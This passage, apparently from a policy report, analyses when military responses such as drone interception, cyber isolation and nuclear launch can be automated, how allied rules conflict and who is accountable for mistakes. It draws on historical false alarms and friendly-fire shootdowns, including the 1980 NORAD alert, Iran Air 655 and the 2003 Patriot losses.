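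For nuclear weapons, 1,000 is much too low a value for the harm from a mistake. At 100,000, the system would break even if it made one mistake in 25,000 years. Soviet designers seem to have thought on this scale. One of them told Podvig that an unauthorised launch was supposed to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but this was a design target that nobody could have tested.

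### Shooting down drones and disconnecting computers

Local defence resembles the last row of the table. If a machine shoots down a harmless drone, the drone's owner loses a drone. Schwartz and Horowitz, who oppose automating nuclear launches, accept more autonomy in conventional drones with suitable safeguards, partly because these drones do far less damage than nuclear weapons. The loss stays small only if the rule cannot mistake an airliner for a drone. Otherwise, local defence belongs with the rows that show large losses.

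The commitment argument hardly matters for air defence, because a government whose town is under attack already wants to shoot. Interception will also deter few attacks with cheap drones. If an attacker gains 10 when a drone gets through and loses 1 when it does not, the attacker gains on average until the defenders stop 10/(10 + 1), or 91 percent, of the drones. The main reason to automate air defence is therefore to stop more drones, particularly in a large raid, when officers cannot approve every shot.

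In cyber defence, governments can let automated systems disconnect the government's own infected computers without also letting them counterattack. The harm a mistake can do depends on whose computers the response affects. Disconnecting a ministry's infected computers may interrupt its work for an afternoon. An automatic counterattack could damage a hospital whose computers the attacker had hijacked, or hit an uninvolved third country.

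Automatic strikes on Russian territory, even with conventional missiles, would be much closer to the nuclear case because Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. Committing in advance would also help NATO most here, since Moscow has the most reason to doubt that the allies would agree to such strikes. But the governments that might hesitate to strike Russia after an attack would first have to approve the rule. If each of the 32 allies could switch the system off, Moscow could pressure the most reluctant one during the crisis, as it can now. If none could, each would be promising in advance to join a war that its own parliament might oppose.

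## Writing response rules that machines and several allies can follow

Local air defence is the easiest kind of response to automate, but even there somebody has to write the rule. A pilot ordered to shoot down hostile drones understands that she should avoid doing it over a school, while software applies only the conditions that people wrote into it. A commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that people should exercise their judgement before an engagement, with full information and no time pressure, rather than during a fight that machines conduct in seconds. But people who write rules calmly can still overlook something, so they should test the rule on awkward cases before they connect it to a weapon.

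### The parts of a rule

The draft below is for drones that cross a border into closed airspace, like the no-fly zone Poland is planning. The figures are invented.

| Part | What it settles | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the rule | An object crosses the border inbound, below 3,000 metres, at 150 to 700 km/h |
| Standard of evidence | How sure the system must be | Radar and one other kind of sensor agree on the track for 30 seconds. The object sends no civil transponder code, does not answer the military query and is not on the list of friendly flights |
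| Permitted action | What the system may do | Launch one interceptor drone, and a second if the first misses |
| Area | Where it may do so | The closed zone, 60 km deep, except above listed towns |
| Time limit | When permission ends | Six hours after an officer switches the rule on |
| Ammunition limit | How much it may fire | 12 interceptors, after which it stops and asks |
| Means of cancelling | Who can stop it | The officer at the battery or at the operations centre |
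| Record | What investigators can check | Sensor data, the version of the rule, the result of each test and the name of the officer who switched it on |

American policy already requires several of these parts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, to break off or request operator input. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and data sources that the staff can audit. It sets no ammunition limit, but a limit is useful because it caps the damage when the rest of the rule is wrong.

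### Four hard cases

The drone that crossed into Estonia in May 2026 was probably a stray Ukrainian one, but it would probably have met every condition in the draft. Firing would still have been right, because the Estonian military shot it down for the danger to people below, which did not depend on who had sent it. Ownership matters more afterwards, because a minister who reads an hour later that the shot was a reply to a Russian attack starts from a false belief. The record should therefore contain only what the sensors measured. The draft does worse with crewed friendly aircraft. Nobody had told the F-16 pilot over Poland in July about the Ukrainian MiG-29 he nearly shot down, so it would presumably have been missing from the list too, and a fighter can easily fly within the draft's range of speeds.

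A light aircraft whose electrical system has failed is a more dangerous case. It sends no code, answers no query and may cruise at about 200 km/h, close to the 180 km/h of a Shahed-type drone. Requiring a second sensor doesn't help, because both would correctly report an aircraft. But in the earlier example of a town 60 km from the border, defenders would have time to stop anything slower than 225 km/h even if permission took five minutes. The rule can therefore send every object below that speed to an officer without weakening the defence, as long as few come at once. A business jet can fly as fast as a jet-powered drone, so above 225 km/h the rule must also require evidence, from a camera or the radar reflection, that the object is too small to carry a person. If that evidence is unclear, an officer decides.

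An enemy might also create a false track by sending misleading signals to a radar. A microphone or camera would not confirm it, which is why the rules require two kinds of sensor. But if the enemy plants the track in the network that allies share, both feeds may seem to agree, so the battery should also check the object with its own sensor. The American directive counts spoofing, decoys and jamming among the causes of failure, so a battery that fires at nothing has failed even if its software worked exactly as written. If the enemy tricked a battery with 30 interceptors into firing all 12 that the limit allows, it would have 18 left.

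The opposite trick is to give a real drone an airliner's transponder code. The draft would let the drone through. No airliner should be in the closed zone, so a civil code there should alert an officer rather than clear the aircraft automatically.

Finally, jamming may cut the battery off from the operations centre. The battery then cannot receive an order to stop or an updated list of friendly flights, and because an aircraft at 900 km/h covers 150 km in ten minutes, the old list is soon out of date. The centre cannot correct the battery if it keeps firing, but a rule that it must stop would let the enemy disarm it with a jammer. The best solution is probably to require approval from the crew beside the launcher, who still have their own radar. A launcher with nobody nearby would have to hold its fire, which is a reason to keep crews close to the most important launchers.

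### Which actions a machine may start

Phua (2026), in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, a commentary for the Singapore international studies school RSIS, proposes four questions to ask before acting on a warning from an AI-enabled system. Can others see the response? Can the alliance undo it if the first assessment was wrong? Does it commit the alliance to something hard to get out of? Does it rule out other choices before leaders are sure what is happening?

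Phua wants crisis procedures to distinguish internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible movements, public signals and alliance commitments, but does not say which of these a machine may start. The table sorts actions into three groups based on the four questions. In the automatic group, the machine acts and reports. In the supervised group, it acts while a person watches and can stop it.

| Action | Visible? | Reversible? | Committing? | Narrowing? | Group |
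|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert another headquarters | No | Yes | No | No | Automatic |
| Call an intruder by radio | Yes | Yes | No | No | Automatic |
| Isolate the government's own infected computers | Barely | Yes | No | No | Automatic |
| Launch fighters to look | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Slightly | Supervised |
| Shoot down a drone in closed airspace | Yes | No | Slightly | Slightly | Supervised |
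| Move missile launchers towards the border | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Human only |
| Fire on a crewed aircraft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Human only |
| Strike the attacker's territory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Human only |
| Apply Article 5 | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes | Human only |

Interception belongs in the middle group because waiting can do irreversible harm, such as when a drone hits a block of flats. Phua's four questions alone might put it in the last group, because shooting down a drone is visible and irreversible. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too risky, but none of the questions is about the harm that waiting can cause.

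Moving the missile launchers is only partly reversible. A crew can drive them back within hours, but by then Russia may have moved its own forces. Phua worries most that a sensible precaution can change the situation while leaders are still trying to understand it. The number of fighters launched matters for the same reason. One pair taking off is routine, but if software launched every alert pair from Norway to Romania at once, it might look like the start of an air campaign. The rule for launching fighters therefore needs to limit how many may take off before a person has to approve more.

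Article 5 is the easiest case. Lieutenant Colonel Herwin Meerveld of the Dutch defence ministry told an Estonian defence conference that it was a political decision that people should not confuse with military AI (TalTech, *Who makes the decision on the battlefield*, 2026).

### One drone and three national rules

A rule that works for one country may be illegal or unacceptable for its ally. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes three allies on one network. Ally A requires a person to authorise each engagement. Ally B allows automatic fire within an area it has approved beforehand. Ally C treats the same engagement as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorisation.

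Suppose B's battery stands on C's soil and relies on A's radar. A drone crosses the border at 300 km/h towards the town 60 km away, so it will arrive in 12 minutes. As before, defenders need 11 minutes plus the time it takes to get permission.

| Whose rule governs | What the system does | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest (A's) | Waits for an officer, who takes five minutes | 16 minutes | The drone gets through |
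| The weapon owner's (B's) | Fires by itself inside the approved area | 11 minutes | The defenders stop it |
| The territorial state's (C's) | Fires by itself if the drone threatens C | 11 minutes | The defenders stop it |

Applying the weapon owner's rules is closest to present practice, since national caveats already apply to each country's jets. But A's radar would then guide a shot that A's rules forbid. If A owned the battery and B the radar, the system would wait, even with the same drone and the same town.

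The territorial state, C, has a good claim to have its rule apply because the airspace is its own and the debris lands on its people. It can also ask an ally to withdraw its battery. But if the drone is only passing through C towards another country, C may not regard shooting it down as self-defence. Under C's rule, the battery in the best position would then not fire.

The three allies' rules are strict about different things, so applying the strictest limit on every point produces a rule tighter than any of them would have written alone. Suppose 100 drones cross, of which 80 enter B's approved area and 70 threaten C. The system may engage only the drones that meet both conditions, which is between 50 and 70 of them, and A's officer still has to approve each one.

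People face the same problem without autonomous weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes an officer who has ninety seconds to decide on a coalition strike and has to ask a lawyer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own.

### Oktenli's proposal

Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, recommends that each ally declare in machine-readable form what it permits before the allies field a shared system. By default, the system would apply the most restrictive declaration and log which one it had used. The allies would also practise handling disagreements in exercises. Oktenli fears that otherwise a permissive ally's rule could commit the whole coalition to a strike that its cautious members never authorised. He thinks a coalition commander could not prevent this, because NATO's targeting process runs through deliberate decision points that autonomous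 weapons are meant to outpace. He considers such a crisis foreseeable but not yet under way.

Following the strictest ally's rule may restore the delay that automation was supposed to remove. Whether that delay is acceptable depends partly on what the cautious ally contributes. Suppose A's radar provides the extra 40 km of warning from the earlier example. A five-minute approval is then fast enough against a drone at 300 km/h, and a one-minute approval is just fast enough against one at 500 km/h. If the others left A out and fired automatically without its radar, the faster drone would get through. Accepting A's rule is therefore worthwhile in this example, provided that A delegates the approval to an officer on the spot.

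The approval must also involve real judgement. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* discusses whether the people supposedly in the loop are doing anything. If twenty requests reach A's officer in a minute, she has three seconds for each. The allies would then suffer most of the delay and get little of the judgement that A's rule was meant to ensure. They also don't share the danger equally. A parliament a thousand kilometres from the border might insist on an approval when the delay endangers a town in another country.

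Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* proposes a longer scheme meant to avoid the delay. The scheme, written for coalitions in the Indo-Pacific, would require cryptographic signatures from participating governments before a weapon could fire. One signature would be enough to intercept a confirmed incoming threat, because there isn't time for several capitals to approve the shot. Attacks on types of target that the allies had vetted in advance could require a majority, and all other attacks could require unanimity.

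This removes the wait for other governments, though a response may still have to wait for a person's approval. The scheme limits the coalition to the most permissive level that every member can endorse. If A insists on approving each shot, automatic interception is above that level, and the single signature cannot authorise it. The scheme is fast only if the cautious allies have already accepted automatic defence against missiles and drones.

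That condition is easier to meet in a small alliance. According to Geopolitical Monitor, the United States permits supervised automatic engagement for defined defensive purposes, and South Korea has tended to resist bans that would cover defensive autonomy. Following the stricter of their two rules might therefore constrain either country little. Japan is more restrictive, so if it joined the same operation, all three would have to accept a lower limit on automation.

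Under the same scheme, a weapon that lost contact with the coalition would fall back to its most conservative standing authority and would need new authorisation after the link returned. This protects against mistakes better than the border rule above, but it gives an adversary who jams the link more power over the weapon.

Declaring the limits also has a drawback. In an earlier article, *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), Oktenli suggests that allies could publish standard profiles of what their systems may do and when a person must review it, and warns that adversaries will otherwise probe the differences between allied rules. But published profiles would save adversaries some of that probing, so allies should probably share the exact figures only with one another. Oktenli's other main proposal, a common, tested procedure for halting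 any coalition system, whichever country owns it, does not have this drawback.

Allies with identical rules may still get different behaviour from their machines. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* imagines two machines that must receive a verification result before a deadline. One receives it in time, but the other is busier, misses the deadline and does whatever its designers specified for that case. Learned models add another source of variation. In a 2025 experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of the same text prompt, with deliberate randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers until the researchers changed how the computer grouped its calculations. The experiment did not involve weapons, but it supports the Eurasia Review article's advice to replay identical inputs on every ally's machines before relying on them.

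Updates can also cause a mismatch. Mavračić's *Boundary Crossing* describes three drones that operate under three countries' rules and find a possible target 47 seconds after new rules arrive. An investigator would need to know which version each drone was using, so the record has to include it.

### American and German policy

The American directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats said it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

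Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend manned installations, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against urgent or massed attacks. These systems must target objects, not people. The draft border rule would fit this exemption if it protected an American air base in Poland and an operator could stop it. It is less clear that a rule protecting a Polish town would fit, because a town may not count as an installation. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover cyber systems.

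CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon seems not to have published a new version by early December. US senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies (Gallego, 2026).

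Other documents point towards looser control. American targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisages systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Pentagon oversight also has gaps. Congressional auditors surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, but a cautious ally relying on an American declaration would want to know who checks that the software still follows it.

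Oktenli gives Germany as an example of a more restrictive country. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control, and promised to press for an international ban on them. This objection is narrower than Ally A's, because a battery that an officer can stop is still under some human control. The agreement was also a political programme rather than a law, and the coalition that wrote it has left office. Germany's partners would need a current declaration from Berlin before they programmed any response rules.

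### Who answers for a mistake

Oktenli names three parties that could be held responsible if the system shoots down a light aircraft and kills the pilot: the state that owned the weapon, the state whose sensors supplied the data, and the commander who set the threshold in the network. He says nobody has chosen among them in advance.

The general law of state responsibility gives a partial answer. A state is responsible for what its own armed forces do, so B would normally be responsible for its battery. A state can also be responsible if it knowingly helps another to break the law. A could be responsible on this basis, but only if it knew enough about how B would use its data. C's consent to the battery would not excuse B if the shot was unlawful.

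Individual guilt is harder to establish. The American directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but a criminal court would usually need proof of intent, knowledge or serious neglect. An officer who activated an approved rule that then failed in a way nobody had foreseen might not be guilty of any crime. Responsibility can be unclear even in a war. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends drones against a particular group of tanks, but the group scatters before they arrive, and the drones' search for single tanks leads to a breach of the law. It is uncertain whether the commander would be held responsible.

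Compensation is the easiest part to settle. NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces already covers many accidents of this kind in peacetime. The host country pays the victims and recovers 75 percent from the country whose force alone caused the damage. If nobody can tell whose force was responsible, the countries concerned split the cost equally. That arrangement suits a shot that depended on several countries' machines. To make individuals accountable, each participating government could name the minister who approved the rule and the officer who may switch it on. Its parliament would then know whom to question, even though a court might still acquit both.

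### The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

NATO's current plan for its border with Russia and Belarus avoids most of these conflicts by leaving the final decision to people. The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative will place sensors and drones along 3,500 km, according to TechRadar. AI will help detect and track threats and will control fleets of drones, including while they hover for hours to watch for incursions. A human operator will have the final say on whether a drone strikes.

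The allies have, in effect, adopted A's rule. B and C lose some speed, but no government has to explain to its parliament why a machine chose a target. The system can also combine one ally's radar with another's interceptor without the allies first agreeing whose threshold for automatic fire applies. National caveats can still delay the operator, who may need a minister's consent. The initiative's data network is supposed to link sensors, drones, satellites and the members' information systems. An American spokesperson, Major Matt Blubaugh, says that a drone's effectiveness depends on how well it fits into this network.

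The compromise should work well against a few drones at a time, but a large raid would strain it. Suppose 200 drones cross together at 180 km/h, 60 km from their targets. They take 20 minutes to arrive, and detection, identification and interception use 11 of those minutes, which leaves nine for approval. Ten officers who each approve one drone a minute can approve 90 in that time, and the other 110 get through. If each approval covers three drones, the officers can approve all 200 in about seven minutes. This works only if the battery has enough interceptors and every object in a group is hostile.

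The allies could keep the border rule in reserve for raids too large even for group approval. An officer would switch it on for half an hour, and it would cover only small, fast, uncrewed objects in the closed zone. Slower drones could stay in the officers' queue, which would be shorter without the fast ones. The governments would have to agree beforehand how many incoming drones justify switching the rule on, and whether A's radar keeps supplying data once it is on.

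## What automated defence and warning systems have done in practice

Armed forces have used automated systems to detect attacks for decades, and some of these systems can also fire. In most of the disasters involving them, a person gave the order to fire after looking at a screen, so it matters whether the data were wrong or the person misread them.

### The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

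Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at two Pentagon command posts and at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that senior officers held an emergency conference and that launch crews for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Test data had entered the live warning system by mistake, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Officers recognised the error within three minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

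At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The Strategic Air Command screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while a Pentagon screen showed missiles from submarines.

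Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and officers at each post were seeing something different. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the emergency procedure was still running.

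A faulty chip worth 46 cents caused the false missile alert. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Jimmy Carter, engineers then changed the program to catch the error. When the error recurred on 6 June, the change did not immediately work, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later changed the test message. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now usually had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors themselves first.

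One of the alarms led to a 3 a.m. phone call to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.

In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than a few missiles. Podvig reports that an investigating commission blamed software that had misread a satellite's signal in difficult light. Podvig thinks people exaggerate how close this came to war, because higher command posts would probably have recognised the error too and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction had sent about thirty Soviet missile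 command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed.

### Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system, which connects its radar, computers and missiles, correctly tracked the Airbus as it climbed. But an operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Others then reported the airliner as an F-14 descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

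A navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and had recorded a steady climb. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. The display design made this mistake easier, because the large screens did not show altitude and a smaller one showed only the current figure, so someone had to notice the trend while under attack. The recorded data were right in this case, although an analyst told American Homefront Project (2025) that what people see on a screen can be deceptive. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless.

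In the second case, the machine's data were wrong. On 8 January 2020, Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation, but it had left its airspace open. According to Iran's accident report, the crew of a Tor, a mobile short-range missile launcher near Tehran, had moved it without realigning it, so its headings were off by more than 100 degrees. Flight 752, climbing away from Tehran's airport, therefore seemed to be coming from another direction. The operator reported the target and got no answer. He fired less than three minutes after the airliner took off, and again about half a minute later. All 176 people on board died.

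An Iranian general said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The Iranian report said that the rules required him to hold his fire if he could not reach his commanders, which conflicts with the common description of the case as a failure of delegated authority. He was physically able to fire without permission.

### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait using the American Patriot ground-based missile system shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The battery had wrongly classified the jet as a missile of the type that homes in on radars. The jet was not answering identification queries, probably because of a power fault. The crew had about a minute to decide and could not check the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived.

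The British inquiry found that the software's description of such a missile was too broad and that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre explains in his 2018 book *Army of None* that an officer had ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

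The US Army credited Patriot with destroying all nine ballistic missiles it engaged during the invasion. It also hit the two friendly jets, so two of its eleven hits were mistakes. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the campaign. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many batteries, even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody.

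### Friendly fire since 2024

On 22 December 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen attacked an American carrier group in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a returning F/A-18 for one of the missiles and shot it down, though both airmen ejected safely. Another missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet.

According to the navy inquiry described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's friend-or-foe equipment was not working and the people on watch did not know it. The link that shares aircraft positions had been dropping out for days, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Investigators still blamed the captain because they judged the decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him. Marine Corps Times' *Five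 minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on duty as battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. The navy later found the friend-or-foe problem on other types of ship and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

During Iranian missile and drone attacks on 2 March 2026, in the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. All six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported the next day that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Congressional Research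 Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) counted four F-15Es destroyed in the war by October, including these three.

On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that a preliminary investigation blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident* (Pavithran, 2026) describes inconsistent Iranian statements. An Iranian news agency first credited Iran's air defences, then withdrew the report, and a spokesman later said the Americans had deliberately hit their own jet.

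If the early accounts are right, pilots made the mistakes in both cases, so the losses weaken the claim that a person in control will prevent friendly fire and are not evidence against automatic fire.

The day before the F-15Es went down, a drone killed six American soldiers at the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the soldiers had heard an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier and that radar never detected the drone. An automatic launcher relying on that radar would not have fired.

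### Ship guns, Iron Dome and the interception figures

Automated defences have done best against weapons that leave a crew only seconds to respond. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can find, track and fire at a missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Its range is about two kilometres at most, a distance that a missile flying at 1,000 km/h covers in about seven seconds. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to stop a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. In 1987 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship, killing 37 sailors.

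Phalanx has also hit unintended targets. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx destroyed a practice drone and then fired at the falling wreckage, and its rounds killed an officer on a nearby ship. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target, though both airmen survived.

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for empty ground. In November 2012 the Israeli military counted 1,506 rockets from Gaza. Iron Dome destroyed 421, another 875 fell in open areas, 58 fell in built-up areas and 152 failed at launch. The military put the success rate at 84 percent of the rockets the system fired at. The share of all rockets destroyed was 28 percent, but this is a poor measure of performance because the system was not meant to stop most of them.

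The people who ran Iron Dome also produced those figures. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied videos of the interceptors' smoke trails and argued that few had approached at an angle that could destroy a warhead. He put the true success rate below 10 percent. Israel's low casualties make that hard to believe, although sirens and shelters also saved people.

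The US Army's claims for Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War give reason to be sceptical of official figures. The Army said the system had succeeded in about 70 percent of its engagements over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel, but congressional auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent. The other engagements did not necessarily fail, but nobody could show that they had succeeded. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery never fired at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. After about 100 hours of continuous operation, the battery's clock had drifted by a third of a second, so its radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

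On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel said that it and its partners had stopped 99 percent of them. American officials told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed on their own and that at least nine had hit air bases. If nine of the roughly 60 working missiles got through, the defenders stopped 85 percent of the most dangerous weapons. That is still impressive, but anyone planning ballistic missile defence should use 85 percent rather than 99.

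### Why rare threats make accurate systems err

A system that is nearly always right can be wrong about many of its targets if real threats are rare. In a hypothetical example, a radar follows 10,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile. The system catches 99 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, so it flags about 20 real threats and 10 harmless objects. About a third of the objects it flags are therefore harmless. That share falls sharply as the number of attackers rises, even if the system's accuracy stays the same.

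| Hostile tracks out of 10,000 | Real threats flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Share of targets that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 34% |
| 200 | 198 | 10 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 1,980 | 8 | 0.4% |

This is another reason to switch on an automatic rule only during a large raid. Most of the rule's targets would be harmless on a quiet day, compared with a much smaller share during a raid. Even then, the ten harmless objects in the third row could include an airliner.

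An independent check can reduce the errors. If a second sensor confirms 95 percent of the real threats but only 10 percent of the harmless objects, the system correctly targets about 19 of the 20 hostile tracks and wrongly targets about one harmless object, but roughly one more attacker gets through. NORAD had such a check in 1980 because it could compare its messages with the satellites and radars, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had none.

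Nuclear warning is the extreme case. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences among American warning officers from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 to assess possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a higher-level conference with more senior people, and none was an attack. An automated system set to retaliate on the evidence behind any of those four alarms would have started a nuclear war by mistake.

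### What the reliable systems have in common

Phalanx and Iron Dome each have the narrow task of detecting and hitting objects with a distinctive speed and path, and few harmless aircraft fly like a rocket or a sea-skimming missile. In wartime there is usually little civil traffic within a close-in gun's short range. The harm from an error is also limited. Nobody died when Iron Dome shot down an Israeli military drone in 2021, though the officer's death in the 1989 exercise shows that an error can still be serious.

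Patriot also had a narrow task in 2003, and it apparently performed well against ballistic missiles. But a friendly jet could resemble the objects its rules covered, the skies were crowded, and its errors killed pilots. Having a narrow task did not make up for these other conditions. The launcher near Tehran and the cruiser Vincennes each operated close to a civil airport, where a mistake could kill hundreds.

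For a border defence, this suggests that closing the airspace, as Poland plans to do, may improve safety more than a small software upgrade, because it keeps airliners out of the system's reach.

### Whether people prevented disasters or caused them

Supporters of human control can cite 1979, 1980 and 1983, when officers recognised that alarms were false. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the computers had failed but the human part of the system had worked. They also noticed confusion afterwards and doubted whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with false data.

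Supporters of automation can respond that the Vincennes's computers had the right altitude while its crew reported the wrong one. They can also point out that the Soviet pilot who shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 had no automated system that could have misled him, and that the sailors on the Stark died partly because the ship's automatic gun was not in automatic mode.

Both readings are partly right, and the conditions explain much of the difference. The officers who judged the nuclear alarms correctly had a few minutes to consult other sensors. Most of them also had no power to launch anything, so a mistaken report would have gone to someone else before any launch. The crews who fired on airliners and friendly jets mostly had less time and one main source of information, and many believed they were about to die. A person in the loop adds little protection under those conditions.

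Replacing the human operator with an automatic system would not always have helped. At Tehran, an automatic launcher would have used the same false heading. On the Vincennes, a rule to fire only if the aircraft was descending would have prevented the launch, but a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship might not have. A display that showed that the aircraft was climbing could have prevented the error without automating the decision.

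People may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) argues that missile warning encourages this bias, because operators who see a system correctly report "no attack" every day come to overestimate its accuracy.

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for students without the aid. The students risked nothing and were not trained crews, so the size of the effect may be different in a missile battery. Overreliance on automation probably contributed to the loss of the Tornado,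 because the crew that shot it down had learned to trust their system. It cannot explain the Vincennes shootdown, where the crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the system had it right.

### Delaying a nuclear decision

The false warnings have led to a proposal to give the US president more time to decide. Under current policy, the president can launch missiles while an attack is still on its way. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) warns that under this policy the president may fail to respond to a real attack or may respond to a false one. Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander, proposes adding an option he calls "decide under attack".

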